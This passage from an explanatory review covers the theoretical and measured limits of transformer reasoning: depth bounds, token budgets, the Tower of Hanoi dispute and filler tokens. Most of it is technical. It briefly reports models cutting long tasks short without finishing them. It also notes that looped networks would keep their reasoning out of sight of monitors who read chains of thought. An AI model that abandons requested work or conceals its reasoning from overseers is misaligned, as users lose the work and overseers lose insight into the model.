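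Merrill and Sabharwal then trained networks to compose the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, a task that is in theory as hard as composing all 120. The networks had between 6 and 24 layers and had to give the running result at each point in sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements, without reading back what they had output. For each depth, the researchers recorded the longest stretch over which the best network was at least 95% accurate. This length grew much as the theory predicts, with each doubling requiring about 4.8 more layers. Their fitted line gives about 23 rearrangements for 6 layers and about 310 for 24. Adding width was a poor substitute for adding depth, since making a six-layer network eight times as wide raised the length only from about 9 to about 30. Their theorem on width also shows that a network of fixed depth stays within TC0 when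 given a polynomial number of filler tokens, which are fixed tokens that carry no information about the problem.

A network trained only to compose permutations can compose hundreds of them in a single pass. Its depth limits how many it can compose, but that limit rises quickly as layers are added.

### Expressible, learned and able

The theorems are about what a network can express, meaning whether some setting of its weights would give the right answers. They don't establish whether training will find such a setting, or whether a model that has learned mostly from other material will produce the right answer when asked, which is what people usually mean by its ability.

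A proof that no weights will work settles all three questions, since training cannot find weights that don't exist, but a proof that some weights would work settles only the first. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge this limit in their result for written steps. They have shown that a transformer with a polynomial number of steps could solve every problem in P, but they do not claim that any transformer has learned to.

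If the conjecture is right, the negative theorems establish that a network of given depth must fail at some length, but not at which one, so they reveal little about a particular failure. Every real model also has a longest input, and a large enough network could handle all inputs up to any fixed length in one pass. The limit on depth may explain why a model fails on a list of 10,000 rearrangements, but it doesn't explain a failure on a list of two.

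Lee (2026) observed exactly this in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*. Without visible reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, gave the correct order after two rearrangements in 3 of 100 cases. Most of its answers repeated the latest rearrangement as if it were the new order. When it wrote intermediate steps, it was correct in 96 of 100 cases. Composing two rearrangements takes one round of pairing, and nine layers are enough for that according to Merrill and Sabharwal's formula. The theorem therefore cannot explain the failure, and Lee warns against using it to explain errors on inputs of limited length.

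The result of 96 rules out the explanation that the model simply can't compose two rearrangements, since it can when it writes. Its forward pass, as trained, may well lack the ability. But that would be because of what the network has learned, and more training could fix it without adding a layer. The model may also have misunderstood what the bare answer should contain.

Written steps did not make Qwen3.8-27B reliable at every length either. It got every case right at 8, 16 and 32 rearrangements, writing about 230 to 250 tokens per rearrangement. At 64, it found the correct final order in 24 of 25 cases. At 128, it kept the running order correct throughout in 6 of 8 cases, and at 256 in only 1 of 4, although it never reached its output limit. Unlike the network in the proofs, a trained network makes a few mistakes, and in this task a single mistake spoils everything after it. An error in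 one step out of 200 would leave only about 28% of 256-step chains intact. The samples at the longest lengths are very small, but the pattern is what one would expect if small errors accumulate.

Lee also gave ten models documents in which five people swap rooms in pairs up to 1,000 times, and asked the models to reason without running code. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got the final rooms right in all five of the longest documents. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 got four right, Grok 4.7 got one, and the other four models got none. Sonnet used a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000. That is roughly 30 per swap at every length, which is the linear growth that the theorems allow for. GPT-6.2 Sol used only about 11 tokens per swap on the longest documents.

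The four models that scored zero could extract the swaps but could not keep track of the result over 1,000 steps, at least under the test's conditions. When Lee asked them to list the swaps in blocks of 50 lines and had a separate program track the rooms, all four listed every swap correctly. One of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra, used up its limit of 32,768 output tokens on every long document without answering, so its score of zero may reflect the limit more than the model's ability.

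Other current models also do worse as the sequences grow. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, several Gemini, Claude and GPT models handled simple variable assignments well but fell to near zero on the hardest problems. The depth limit predicts this decline when models answer directly, but accumulating errors would also produce it when they write out their steps, so the decline alone does not show which is the cause.

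The same paper reports that transformers trained directly on S5-type tasks failed even at the lengths they had trained on. This failure to learn in one experiment is weak evidence that a transformer cannot express such a task at those lengths, because Merrill and Sabharwal's networks succeeded on a closely related one.

### Learning to write the steps

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) argue in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that a model that has learned to write steps for short problems often won't continue correctly on longer ones. They study an idealised learner that fits every chain of thought up to a certain length and prefers simple solutions. With a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of encoding position, this learner is guaranteed to extend its chains to longer inputs only on problems within TC0. On this account, writing steps lets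 a transformer solve problems outside TC0, but training on short examples doesn't guarantee that it will solve longer ones.

They trace the difficulty to two operations, copying arbitrary strings and finding the latest value stored in a particular place. Both become harder as the text gets longer. They propose giving each place its own label, called a signpost token, and recording changes in value instead of the values alone. If the supply of labels can grow with the problem, the same kind of learner can learn chains of thought that simulate any Turing machine. In experiments with small transformers, ordinary chains of thought did not extend to longer problems on parity, logical formulas or permutations, and the new format helped. It also improved the answers of three existing open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on some of these tasks. Every line of the documents in Lee's test is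 numbered, and the numbers may have given the models similar labels.

Theorists have not settled how far this barrier extends. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that transformers with a chain of thought can be Turing-complete (able to carry out any computation) and still extend to longer inputs. The answer seems to depend on details such as how the network encodes position and how many steps it may take. In practice, the format of the steps matters more for judging ability. It can decide whether a model succeeds, so a wrong answer after 1,000 written steps may reflect poor record-keeping.

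The proofs also idealise the network. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses attention that picks out the best-matching tokens and ignores all others, while real attention gives every token some weight and rounds the result. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, show that the main conclusion still holds under more realistic conditions. In their construction, the values passed between layers are always −1, 0 or 1. After each attention step, the network corrects any value that is off by up to a quarter, so errors cannot build up. They calculate that bfloat16 is precise enough for this to work on texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. However, depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the text's length, so a given network can only handle texts up to some length, though a very large one, even when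 it writes steps.

For a model that fails on long chains, the earlier theory suggests storing numbers more precisely, while the new one suggests using a larger network. Brösamle and Eckstein tried both on small transformers trained to solve Sudoku puzzles by written trial and error. A six-layer network trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens did badly even on puzzles with much shorter solutions. Adding two layers fixed the problem, while moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference.

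They had the most success when the network stopped at intervals, summarized its progress and continued from the summary alone. A 12-layer network trained only on puzzles needing up to 4,096 tokens solved 99.96% of a sample of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, each of which takes between 1 and 9 million tokens. The network only had to consult a short stretch of text at any one time, which fits Kraus and colleagues' diagnosis that looking things up in an ever longer text is a large part of the difficulty.

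### Sequential steps without writing

A transformer can pass intermediate results back through its layers by writing them as tokens or by looping. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times over the whole input before it answers, and each round takes the internal results of the previous round as its input. Researchers call this latent reasoning because the intermediate results never appear as text.

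*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares the two methods in terms of circuits. The number of loops a network needs corresponds to a circuit's depth, and the number of written steps to its size. Loops are therefore more efficient when much of the work can be done in parallel, as it can with permutations. On lists of length 64 from a word problem of the same kind as S5, a looped network scored 0.8% with four loops, about the same as guessing among 120 possibilities, and 100% with six. Six is also the number of rounds needed to combine 64 permutations in pairs, since 64 is 2 to the power of 6. A network with written steps still scored 0.8% with 16 steps and reached 100% with 32.

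Written steps were about as accurate as loops on a task that asks whether two points in a network are connected, with 64 steps scoring 100% and eight loops scoring 99%. Xu and Sato also prove, assuming another standard conjecture, that written steps have an advantage in estimating how many solutions a problem has. The software can pick written tokens at random, which lets a model run many random trials and count the successes, whereas a loop does the same thing every time.

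The TC0 limit thus restricts how many operations can run in sequence, and it applies to direct answers only if the network cannot repeat its layers without writing out steps. A looped network can repeat them, so it can directly answer some problems outside TC0. If such networks came into wide use, a high score without written steps would no longer mean that the task needed little reasoning, and people who monitor models by reading their chains of thought would not see the reasoning.

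## Majority counts and the Tower of Hanoi: failures from too little room to reason

When GPT-5.2 must say immediately whether a list of 101 ones and zeros contains more ones than zeros, it does no better than guessing. Limited depth is an unlikely cause, since a single majority gate solves the problem. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures to a limit on how much information a network can combine while producing one token. Writing out steps avoids this limit, but on some tasks the number of steps has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. A claim that a model can do such a task with reasoning is therefore incomplete without a token budget and a problem size.

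### How much information reaches the next token

Tomlinson and colleagues cut the text at an arbitrary point into a prefix and a suffix. A transformer processes the prefix first, so anything it computes there is a summary that cannot depend on the suffix. Later tokens can also use attention to retrieve particular tokens from the prefix, and the choice of tokens can depend on the suffix. The prefix bandwidth is the number of bits in the summary, and the attention bandwidth is the number of prefix tokens that can be retrieved. A task counts as easy if some fixed pair of bandwidths is enough for inputs of every length, wherever the cut falls.

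Telling whether a list has an even number of ones is easy in this sense, because one bit summarises any prefix. Looking up the 40th item in a list is easy too, because it requires only one token. Composing rearrangements of five objects is also easy, because seven bits can identify any of the 120 possible orders. A task can be hard because of its depth but easy in terms of information, or the other way round. Majority is hard because the summary must include how far the ones are ahead, which takes more bits as the list grows.

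Two other tasks, triplet matching and graph reachability, are hard for similar reasons. In triplet matching, the model gets a list of numbers and must say whether any two of the earlier numbers, added to the last, make a multiple of a given number. In graph reachability, the model must say whether one-way links lead from one point to another.

### Why the number of written tokens must grow

The proof for majority starts with more prefixes than possible summaries. Setting attention aside for now, suppose the summary has one bit. There are then only two possible summaries for the prefixes 111, 011 and 001, so at least two of the prefixes must have the same one. If those are 111 and 011, adding the suffix 001 gives 111001, which has four ones out of six, and 011001, which has three. The right answers are yes and no, but the model has the same summary and suffix in both cases, so it gives the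 same answer and gets one wrong. The other pairs also have suitable suffixes, and the argument works for longer summaries if we use more prefixes.

Attention could reveal the difference between the two lists, so Tomlinson and colleagues add identical decoy digits to both, half ones and half zeros, in the positions the model would attend to. Writing steps doesn't by itself help the model tell the lists apart, because with the same information in both cases it writes the same first token, the same second token, and so on. But each step may attend to new positions, so it needs more decoys. With one bit of summary and one attended token, 12 decoys per written token are enough. If a list has more than about 12 digits for every token in the chain, all the decoys fit, and the model will be wrong on some list of that length. To be right on every list of n digits, it has to write at least about n/12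 tokens. Larger bandwidths reduce the fraction, but the minimum still grows in proportion to n.

Similar arguments show that the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the number of items for triplet matching and the number of links for reachability. Tomlinson and colleagues also describe a method for triplet matching that needs only proportional growth. Some hard tasks need fewer tokens. If each entry in a list gives the position of the next entry to read, following the trail takes one token per step, however long the list is.

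These theorems are about an idealised model. It is a hypothesis that the bandwidths of real transformers stay fixed as the input grows, and a network with larger bandwidths could handle longer lists directly.

### GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with limited room

Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the three tasks at six sizes, from 5 to 101 items, with 500 problems for each. In the majority problems, they made the numbers of ones and zeros as close as possible, so a list of 101 digits had either 50 or 51 ones.

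With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to chance as the problems grew. At low, medium and high effort it was nearly perfect on all three tasks, and it used more reasoning tokens roughly in line with problem size. Gemini 2.5 Pro also fell to chance with its smallest budget, 128 tokens. When it could set its own budget, it used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the longest majority and triplet problems, but its accuracy on the longer majority problems was only about 75%. On easy tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, the models were almost perfect without reasoning and used no more tokens as the lists grew.

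Rising token use fits the theorems but doesn't show that the tokens were necessary, because a model may write more than it needs. For better evidence, the researchers switched off GPT-5.2's own reasoning and asked it to work through each problem in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words before answering. With 50 or 100 words, accuracy on triplet matching and reachability improved only partially. With 200 words, it was nearly perfect, even on the largest problems. The failures at 50 words therefore came from the word limit, as the configuration reading predicts.

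On the majority task, by contrast, GPT-5.2 did badly even when the prompt set no word limit, because it often refused to count the digits one by one or jumped straight to a wrong total. With its own reasoning switched on, it solved the same kind of problem almost every time.

### The Tower of Hanoi on 64,000 tokens

Budgets became the subject of a much more public dispute in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), a group at Apple, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that they could make harder by degrees:

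- In the Tower of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row change sides by sliding or jumping into a single empty space. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
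- In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens. The researchers took 25 samples for each model at each puzzle size. A program checked every move and marked the whole answer wrong if any move was illegal.

On small puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and beyond a certain size both kinds scored almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and practically none with nine. On River Crossing, the models mostly failed from three pairs upward, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. The models also began to write fewer reasoning tokens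 as puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, although most had plenty of their token budget left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

The prompt asked for every move as a bracketed list of three numbers. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, puts the cost at 10 tokens per move after checking with OpenAI's tokenizer. The shortest solutions then compare with the budget as follows:

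| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

The move list for 15 disks is five times as long as the token budget, so failing at that size is not evidence about a model's reasoning. The list for 10 disks takes up less than a sixth of the budget. Twelve disks are a borderline case. One list fits, but the prompt also told the models to include complete move lists in their reasoning, and two copies need 81,900 tokens, which is over the budget.

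### Output limits, impossible crossings and a short program

Critics soon made this calculation. *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a user who repeated the Hanoi test with the original prompts. The user noted that no model could score above zero with more than 13 disks because the answer would not fit. Lawsen made the same objection and added two more.

One concerned River Crossing, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had set such puzzles and marked every answer wrong. In their revised version, they dropped these cases and all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

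For his other objection, Lawsen asked several models for a short Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of a list of moves. They wrote one in under 5,000 tokens with very high accuracy, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. According to The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of the evaluation group METR made a similar argument. He noted that models can immediately write a script for the puzzle, and he considered it good judgement that they tend not to write out thousands of error-prone moves.

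The program is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model only needs to know the method to write it, and the program then carries out the steps. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could carry out the steps itself, and they point out that standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data. Lawsen's request therefore set a different task instead of just giving the model more room for the original one.

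Lawsen's calculations also contained errors. He first assumed that a model would repeat the whole list of moves at every step of its reasoning, so token use grew with the square of the number of moves. On that assumption, a model would use up a 64,000-token budget at six or seven disks, close to where accuracy collapsed. Readers objected that models usually write the list once. His corrected calculation puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks, and he accepts that most models collapsed well before that. The Decoder later reported that Claude Opus wrote most of the piece and that Lawsen had meant it as a joke. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Gary Marcus cited the errors and defended the Apple group's conclusion, stressing that the models already broke down at eight disks.

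In the corrected version, Lawsen argues that models stop early to keep their answers short, and he cites an output that reads "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Sean Goedecke, quoted in Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, reported something similar from his own tests, where models decided early on that hundreds of steps were too many and never began. If they are right, the answers were short because of how models tend to respond to long tasks, and a larger budget would make no difference. The default reading fits this behaviour better than the configuration reading does.

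### Errors well inside the budget

Neither the limit nor a reluctance to write explains an illegal move early in a list. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, after roughly 500 tokens of the answer. With ten disks, it came around move 100 of 1,023. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a similar error by Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, answering without its thinking mode. With seven disks, it made 22 correct moves and then put disk 5 on a peg that already held disk 3. The model had apparently lost track of which disks were where.

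Small mistakes can accumulate here, as they do in long lists of rearrangements. At 99.9% accuracy per token, a model would get all 2,550 tokens for eight disks right only 8% of the time, and it would almost never complete the list for 10. A sudden collapse in the score can therefore come from a small, steady error rate, and need not mean that reasoning breaks down at a particular size.

Shojaee and colleagues tested one version of this explanation by having DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most likely token, which removes the randomness of sampling. The model still collapsed, one disk earlier than before. So random choices were not the main cause, but the most likely token can also be wrong, and such mistakes would accumulate in the same way. A steady error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10.

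The researchers also supplied the solution method in the prompt, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Goedecke reads the results as showing that some models gained about one disk. The Tower of Hanoi result is good evidence that the models had trouble carrying out a method, since the prompt set out the exact procedure. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence, because the method supplied was a search by trial and error, which left the model to find the solution. *LEAD* (2026) tests the same two puzzles with a more informative design. The prompt gives the best strategy and the model writes out the position after every move, so a tester can distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake in recording its effect.

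Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. Each answer was short, so the model was unlikely to cut it short, yet it still failed consistently from about eight disks. One mistake anywhere in the series counted as a failure, so errors could still accumulate. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks and often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

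River Crossing gave the opposite result. On solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably got as many as 100 pairs across with a boat that held four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where few sequences of moves work. The impossible puzzles clearly distorted the original scores for six or more pairs, but they do not explain the failures on the solvable three-pair puzzles. Gemini may have solved those simply because it was better at the puzzle than the models Apple tested.

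The budget explains the failures with 13 or more disks and possibly some with 12, but not those with eight, which came from mistakes in carrying out the steps or, in some runs, from stopping early. Those mistakes were not evidence of a lasting barrier, since three of the models in Lee's room-swap tests reliably handled 1,000 swaps, about as many steps as 10 disks require, though in a different task.

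### Stopping a model partway

Cutting reasoning short also lowers scores on ordinary exam questions. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) stopped Qwen3-14B after a fixed number of reasoning tokens and took the answer option it then rated most likely. If the model had already finished, they used its own answer. On 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it scored 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048, 76.6% after 8,192 and 76.8% with no cut-off. Half the questions needed no written reasoning, about a quarter needed some, and more tokens made almost no difference on the rest.

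The content of the reasoning mattered as well as its length. When Carlon and colleagues replaced the reasoning for one question with reasoning of the same length from another, accuracy fell by 17.8 percentage points.

A tight limit can also reverse which effort setting is more accurate. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models have several such settings, and high effort gives the best final accuracy if the model is allowed to finish. But when Carlon and colleagues cut off high-effort reasoning at the length at which the same model had finished at low or medium effort, the lower settings were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. With a limit of 512 tokens, most of that advantage came from finishing in time.

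A model told to keep within a length limit may not do so. Carlon and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B limits ranging from 512 to 16,384 tokens on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its median length stayed between about 3,700 and 3,900 tokens whatever the limit, and it kept within the 512-token limit only 1.9% of the time. Tomlinson and colleagues also only asked GPT-5.2 to keep to their word limits, but its accuracy changed with the limits, which suggests that it followed them at least roughly.

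### Two and four times the budget

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead started from a generous allowance of 131,072 tokens for a single answer in mathematics or programming. They then let five inexpensive models use up to two or four times as much, either to make several attempts at a problem or to revise one attempt.

Whether extra attempts helped depended on the model and how it used them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 of 60 competition mathematics problems with one answer and 52 when it wrote three answers and picked one. Qwen3-Next-80B fell from 31 to 30 with the same method. In programming, writing two programs and keeping the one that passed more of the published examples added 31 correct solutions across the five models and lost none. Writing three programs and having the model choose between them gained 18 and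 lost 61, despite the larger budget. The model had often failed to return a usable choice. When Yang and colleagues kept the first available program in those cases, an average loss of 8.6 points became a gain of 3.6.

They also give a formula for when revision improves accuracy. If a model gets a share p of its first answers right, then corrects a share r of the wrong ones and makes a share d of the right ones wrong, its accuracy changes by (1 − p)r − pd. If r is 30% and d is 5%, a model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 12.5 points, but one that starts at 90% loses 1.5, so more reasoning can lower the score of a model that was already doing well.

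On the hardest computer tasks, which run in a command-line terminal, Qwen3-Next-80B and GLM-5 solved none of 30, either in one attempt or with the larger allowances. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 43% in one attempt. Too little room to reason was apparently not the two weaker models' only problem, but the test is inconclusive because both used less with the larger allowance than with the smaller one.

Sometimes a model reasons for longer and still makes the same mistake. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 mini would leave code alone when a report described a bug that did not exist. The model left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest setting, a difference within the margin of error. Changing the prompt had a larger effect, and the paper concludes that such models need to be told that making no change is acceptable.

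## Arithmetic answered at once: what extra tokens do when they say nothing

A chain of thought records intermediate results and makes the network compute for longer, and either could explain a higher score. To separate the two, researchers replace the reasoning with filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. If the same filler on every problem still raises the score, something other than the content of written steps is helping.

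### Computation without content

The network processes a filler token much as it processes any other. At each layer, attention can bring in information about the problem from earlier in the text, and the token's internal values can hold results that the network uses when it produces the answer. Filler gives the network more places to work in parallel, which might help with multiplication. For example, the product of 23 and 47 is the sum of 800, 140, 120 and 21, and the network could compute these four smaller products at the same time because none depends on another. Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves sixteen such products. But unlike written steps, filler does not let the network perform more operations in sequence.

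Repeating the problem adds tokens too, and it may also help by letting the network process the first number of an expression with the whole problem available. Attention only covers the current and earlier tokens, so in the first copy the network processes that number without access to the rest of the expression.

For some time, only specially trained models seemed to benefit from filler tokens. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) recounts that Pfau, Merrill and Bowman found in 2024 that filler helped on tasks that split into parallel parts, but only after they trained a model with it. Goyal and colleagues had a similar result with learned "pause" tokens, which did not help standard models.

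### Repeated problems and counting to 300

In December 2025, Greenblatt showed that many newer models can use filler without such training. One of his test sets consists of 3,000 generated expressions with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. The other consists of the 907 competition problems, which come mostly from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle schools, and little-known Hungarian competitions.

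He kept the demand for an immediate answer and the ten solved examples, and changed only what came between the question and the answer. In one version, numbered copies of the problem followed the original. In the other, a line of counting followed it, and the prompt explained that the numbers gave the model extra space to process the problem. These are the scores of Claude Opus 4.5, in per cent:

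| What the model received before answering | Generated arithmetic | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| The problem once | 46.2 | 45.2 |
| The problem twice | 55.1 | 49.2 |
| The problem five times | 59.9 | 51.2 |
| The problem ten times | 60.4 | 51.5 |
| Counting to 30 | 56.5 | 49.0 |
| Counting to 100 | 58.7 | 50.5 |
| Counting to 300 | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| Counting to 1,000 | 55.5 | 51.5 |

The arithmetic scores with counting come from a subset of 600 problems. The model solved 46.8% of these without filler. One extra copy of the problem produced more than half of the gain on arithmetic. Further copies soon stopped helping, and very long filler lowered the arithmetic score again.

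A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that the longer prompt might help only by signaling that a correct answer matters. Greenblatt tested this on the competition problems by promising the model filler and then not supplying it. The model scored 45.8%, about the same as with the plain prompt. It scored 50.4% when he supplied the filler without explaining it and 51.1% when he called the numbers "distractor tokens," so the improvement came from the tokens themselves, however the prompt described them. Dots and placeholder Latin worked about as well as counting.

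On the competition problems, filler closed only about an eighth of the gap between 45% and the 90.6% the model reached with 12,000 reasoning tokens. Most of the benefit of reasoning on these problems therefore came from something filler does not supply, presumably the intermediate results. Greenblatt's data also don't show whether filler helps with anything except arithmetic, because almost all the competition problems involve it.

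With five copies of each problem, Opus 4.5 correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (105), but failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 (there are eight). Greenblatt called the use of filler a very basic form of metacognition, because the network has to divide its work among tokens that give it no guidance. When readers questioned the term, he agreed that he should have qualified it more.

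### Models that gained nothing

Claude Opus 3, from 2024, was the earliest model to benefit measurably, rising from 19.2% to 21.9% on the competition problems with five copies. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3 did not improve significantly on either test set with repeats or filler. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small but much newer model, didn't either. With ten copies of the problem, GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower on arithmetic, while GPT-5.2 rose from 25.0% to 33.3%.

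Greenblatt chose the number of copies and the length of the filler from fuller trials on Anthropic's models, so some other developers' models might have gained with different amounts. Gemini 3 Pro's results also complicate the idea that filler simply adds computation. Ten copies of the problem raised its arithmetic score from 53.2% to 68.3%, but counting to 100 lowered it to 31.8%. On the competition problems, counting to 300 raised its score by seven points.

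Memorised answers could also inflate a score. Greenblatt rejected several well-known collections of problems, including past AIME papers, because Opus 4.5 immediately solved 80% to 90% of them and did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones. A model working out the answers should do worse as problems get harder. On his own set, success fell smoothly with difficulty. He still thinks most problems in that set were in the training data, though probably without their answers. The random expressions avoid memorisation almost entirely, and they show the larger gains.

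### How long a problem a model can solve at once

The percentage of problems a model solves depends on how hard they are, so Greenblatt also expressed the results as a time horizon, the length of problem that a model solves half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated each problem's length as the time a typical AIME qualifier would need to solve it. Given five copies of each problem, Opus 4.5 solved about half of those rated at three to four minutes. Repeating the problem lengthened the horizon by a factor of about 1.3 in models that could benefit from repeats.

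Newer models perform much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports measurements by the UK's AI Security Institute, which put the horizon for competition mathematics without reasoning at 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. The institute cautioned that contamination may have inflated the estimate.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) gives a similar but less precise estimate, probably between 15 and 40 minutes, across a wider range of tasks. Astra scored almost perfectly on so many benchmarks that a curve fitted to the short-answer ones gave 150 minutes, with no useful upper limit. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks of much longer tasks, and assuming Astra would fail them all, reduced this to 19 minutes. The assumption is reasonable, but the result depends largely on it.

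That estimate comes from scores on 897 competition problems, apparently nearly all of Greenblatt's set. Astra got 77% right when it answered immediately, and counting to 500 added 12.4 percentage points. That is close to what Claude Opus 4.5 achieved with 12,000 reasoning tokens. Astra ran at low effort with an instruction to put the answer first, and it used no hidden reasoning tokens in any of the 71,000 responses in the filler tests. But on a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming, counting to 10 lowered the score by 14 points.

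Astra's scores may not come from a network of fixed depth. The news site Forkast reports that the model uses recurrent depth, meaning it runs some layers repeatedly, like the looped transformers Xu and Sato studied.

### Seventeen kinds of filler

Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models with counting as filler. On three of them, Claude Opus 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B, they tried 17 kinds of filler, including prime numbers, the digits of pi, animal names, American states and the word "pause" repeated. Their tasks were four-digit multiplication, nested arithmetic like Greenblatt's, and counting the variables in a short piece of code. Where they could, they prefilled the model's reply with the filler, followed by "Answer:". With ten solved examples in the prompt, counting from 1 to 100 had these effects on some of the models, in per cent correct:

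| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
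| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

The arithmetic results for Opus 4.5 closely match Greenblatt's. DeepSeek and Llama each benefited from the extra tokens on one task but not on another.

Claude Opus 4.6 apparently gained far more, rising from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, but that figure is unreliable. Its developer does not allow prefilling, and when asked to produce filler, the model wrote out reasoning about 90% of the time. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those replies, so the rest were probably answers to easier problems, which the model was less likely to work through in writing. Opus 4.5 shows how large this distortion can be. It scored 67.4% on the replies that remained when it was free to write out reasoning, and about 57% when the prefilled "Answer:" prevented this.

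The position of the filler gives better evidence that Opus 4.5 uses it for computation. Filler placed after a multiplication problem added 8.9 points, while the same filler before the problem added 1.6. On arithmetic, filler added 6.7 points after the problem and took away 1.6 before it. The model can't use tokens before the problem to work on it, because tokens can't attend to later ones. The comparison isn't conclusive, since filler after the problem also increases the distance between question and answer, but it makes a good case when combined with Greenblatt's test in which the model was promised filler it didn't get.

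Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, responded less consistently. When Baherwani and colleagues gave it multiplication problems with no solved examples, filler made of random numbers or the digits of pi lowered its score. With ten examples, these fillers tended to raise the score, while the kinds that had helped most without examples tended to lower it. Counting, for instance, raised the score from 57.3% to 60.9% without examples but lowered it from 70.3% to 67.9% with ten. Differences this small can arise by chance, so the pattern across many kinds of filler is better evidence than any one pair of scores. The kind of filler also mattered much less with examples. With 100 filler tokens, the standard deviation of the effect across the 17 kinds fell from 5.2 points without examples to 1.2 with ten.

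Training did not give Qwen3-235B a lasting ability to use filler either. After reinforcement learning on multiplication, it scored 73.2% without filler and 73.6% with it on 10,000 problems, not a significant difference. Training it to imitate filler sequences written by Opus 4.5 also produced no benefit. Special training made filler useful in the 2024 experiment by Pfau and colleagues, but here it improved the model's direct answers, and filler added no further benefit.

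### Format and attention

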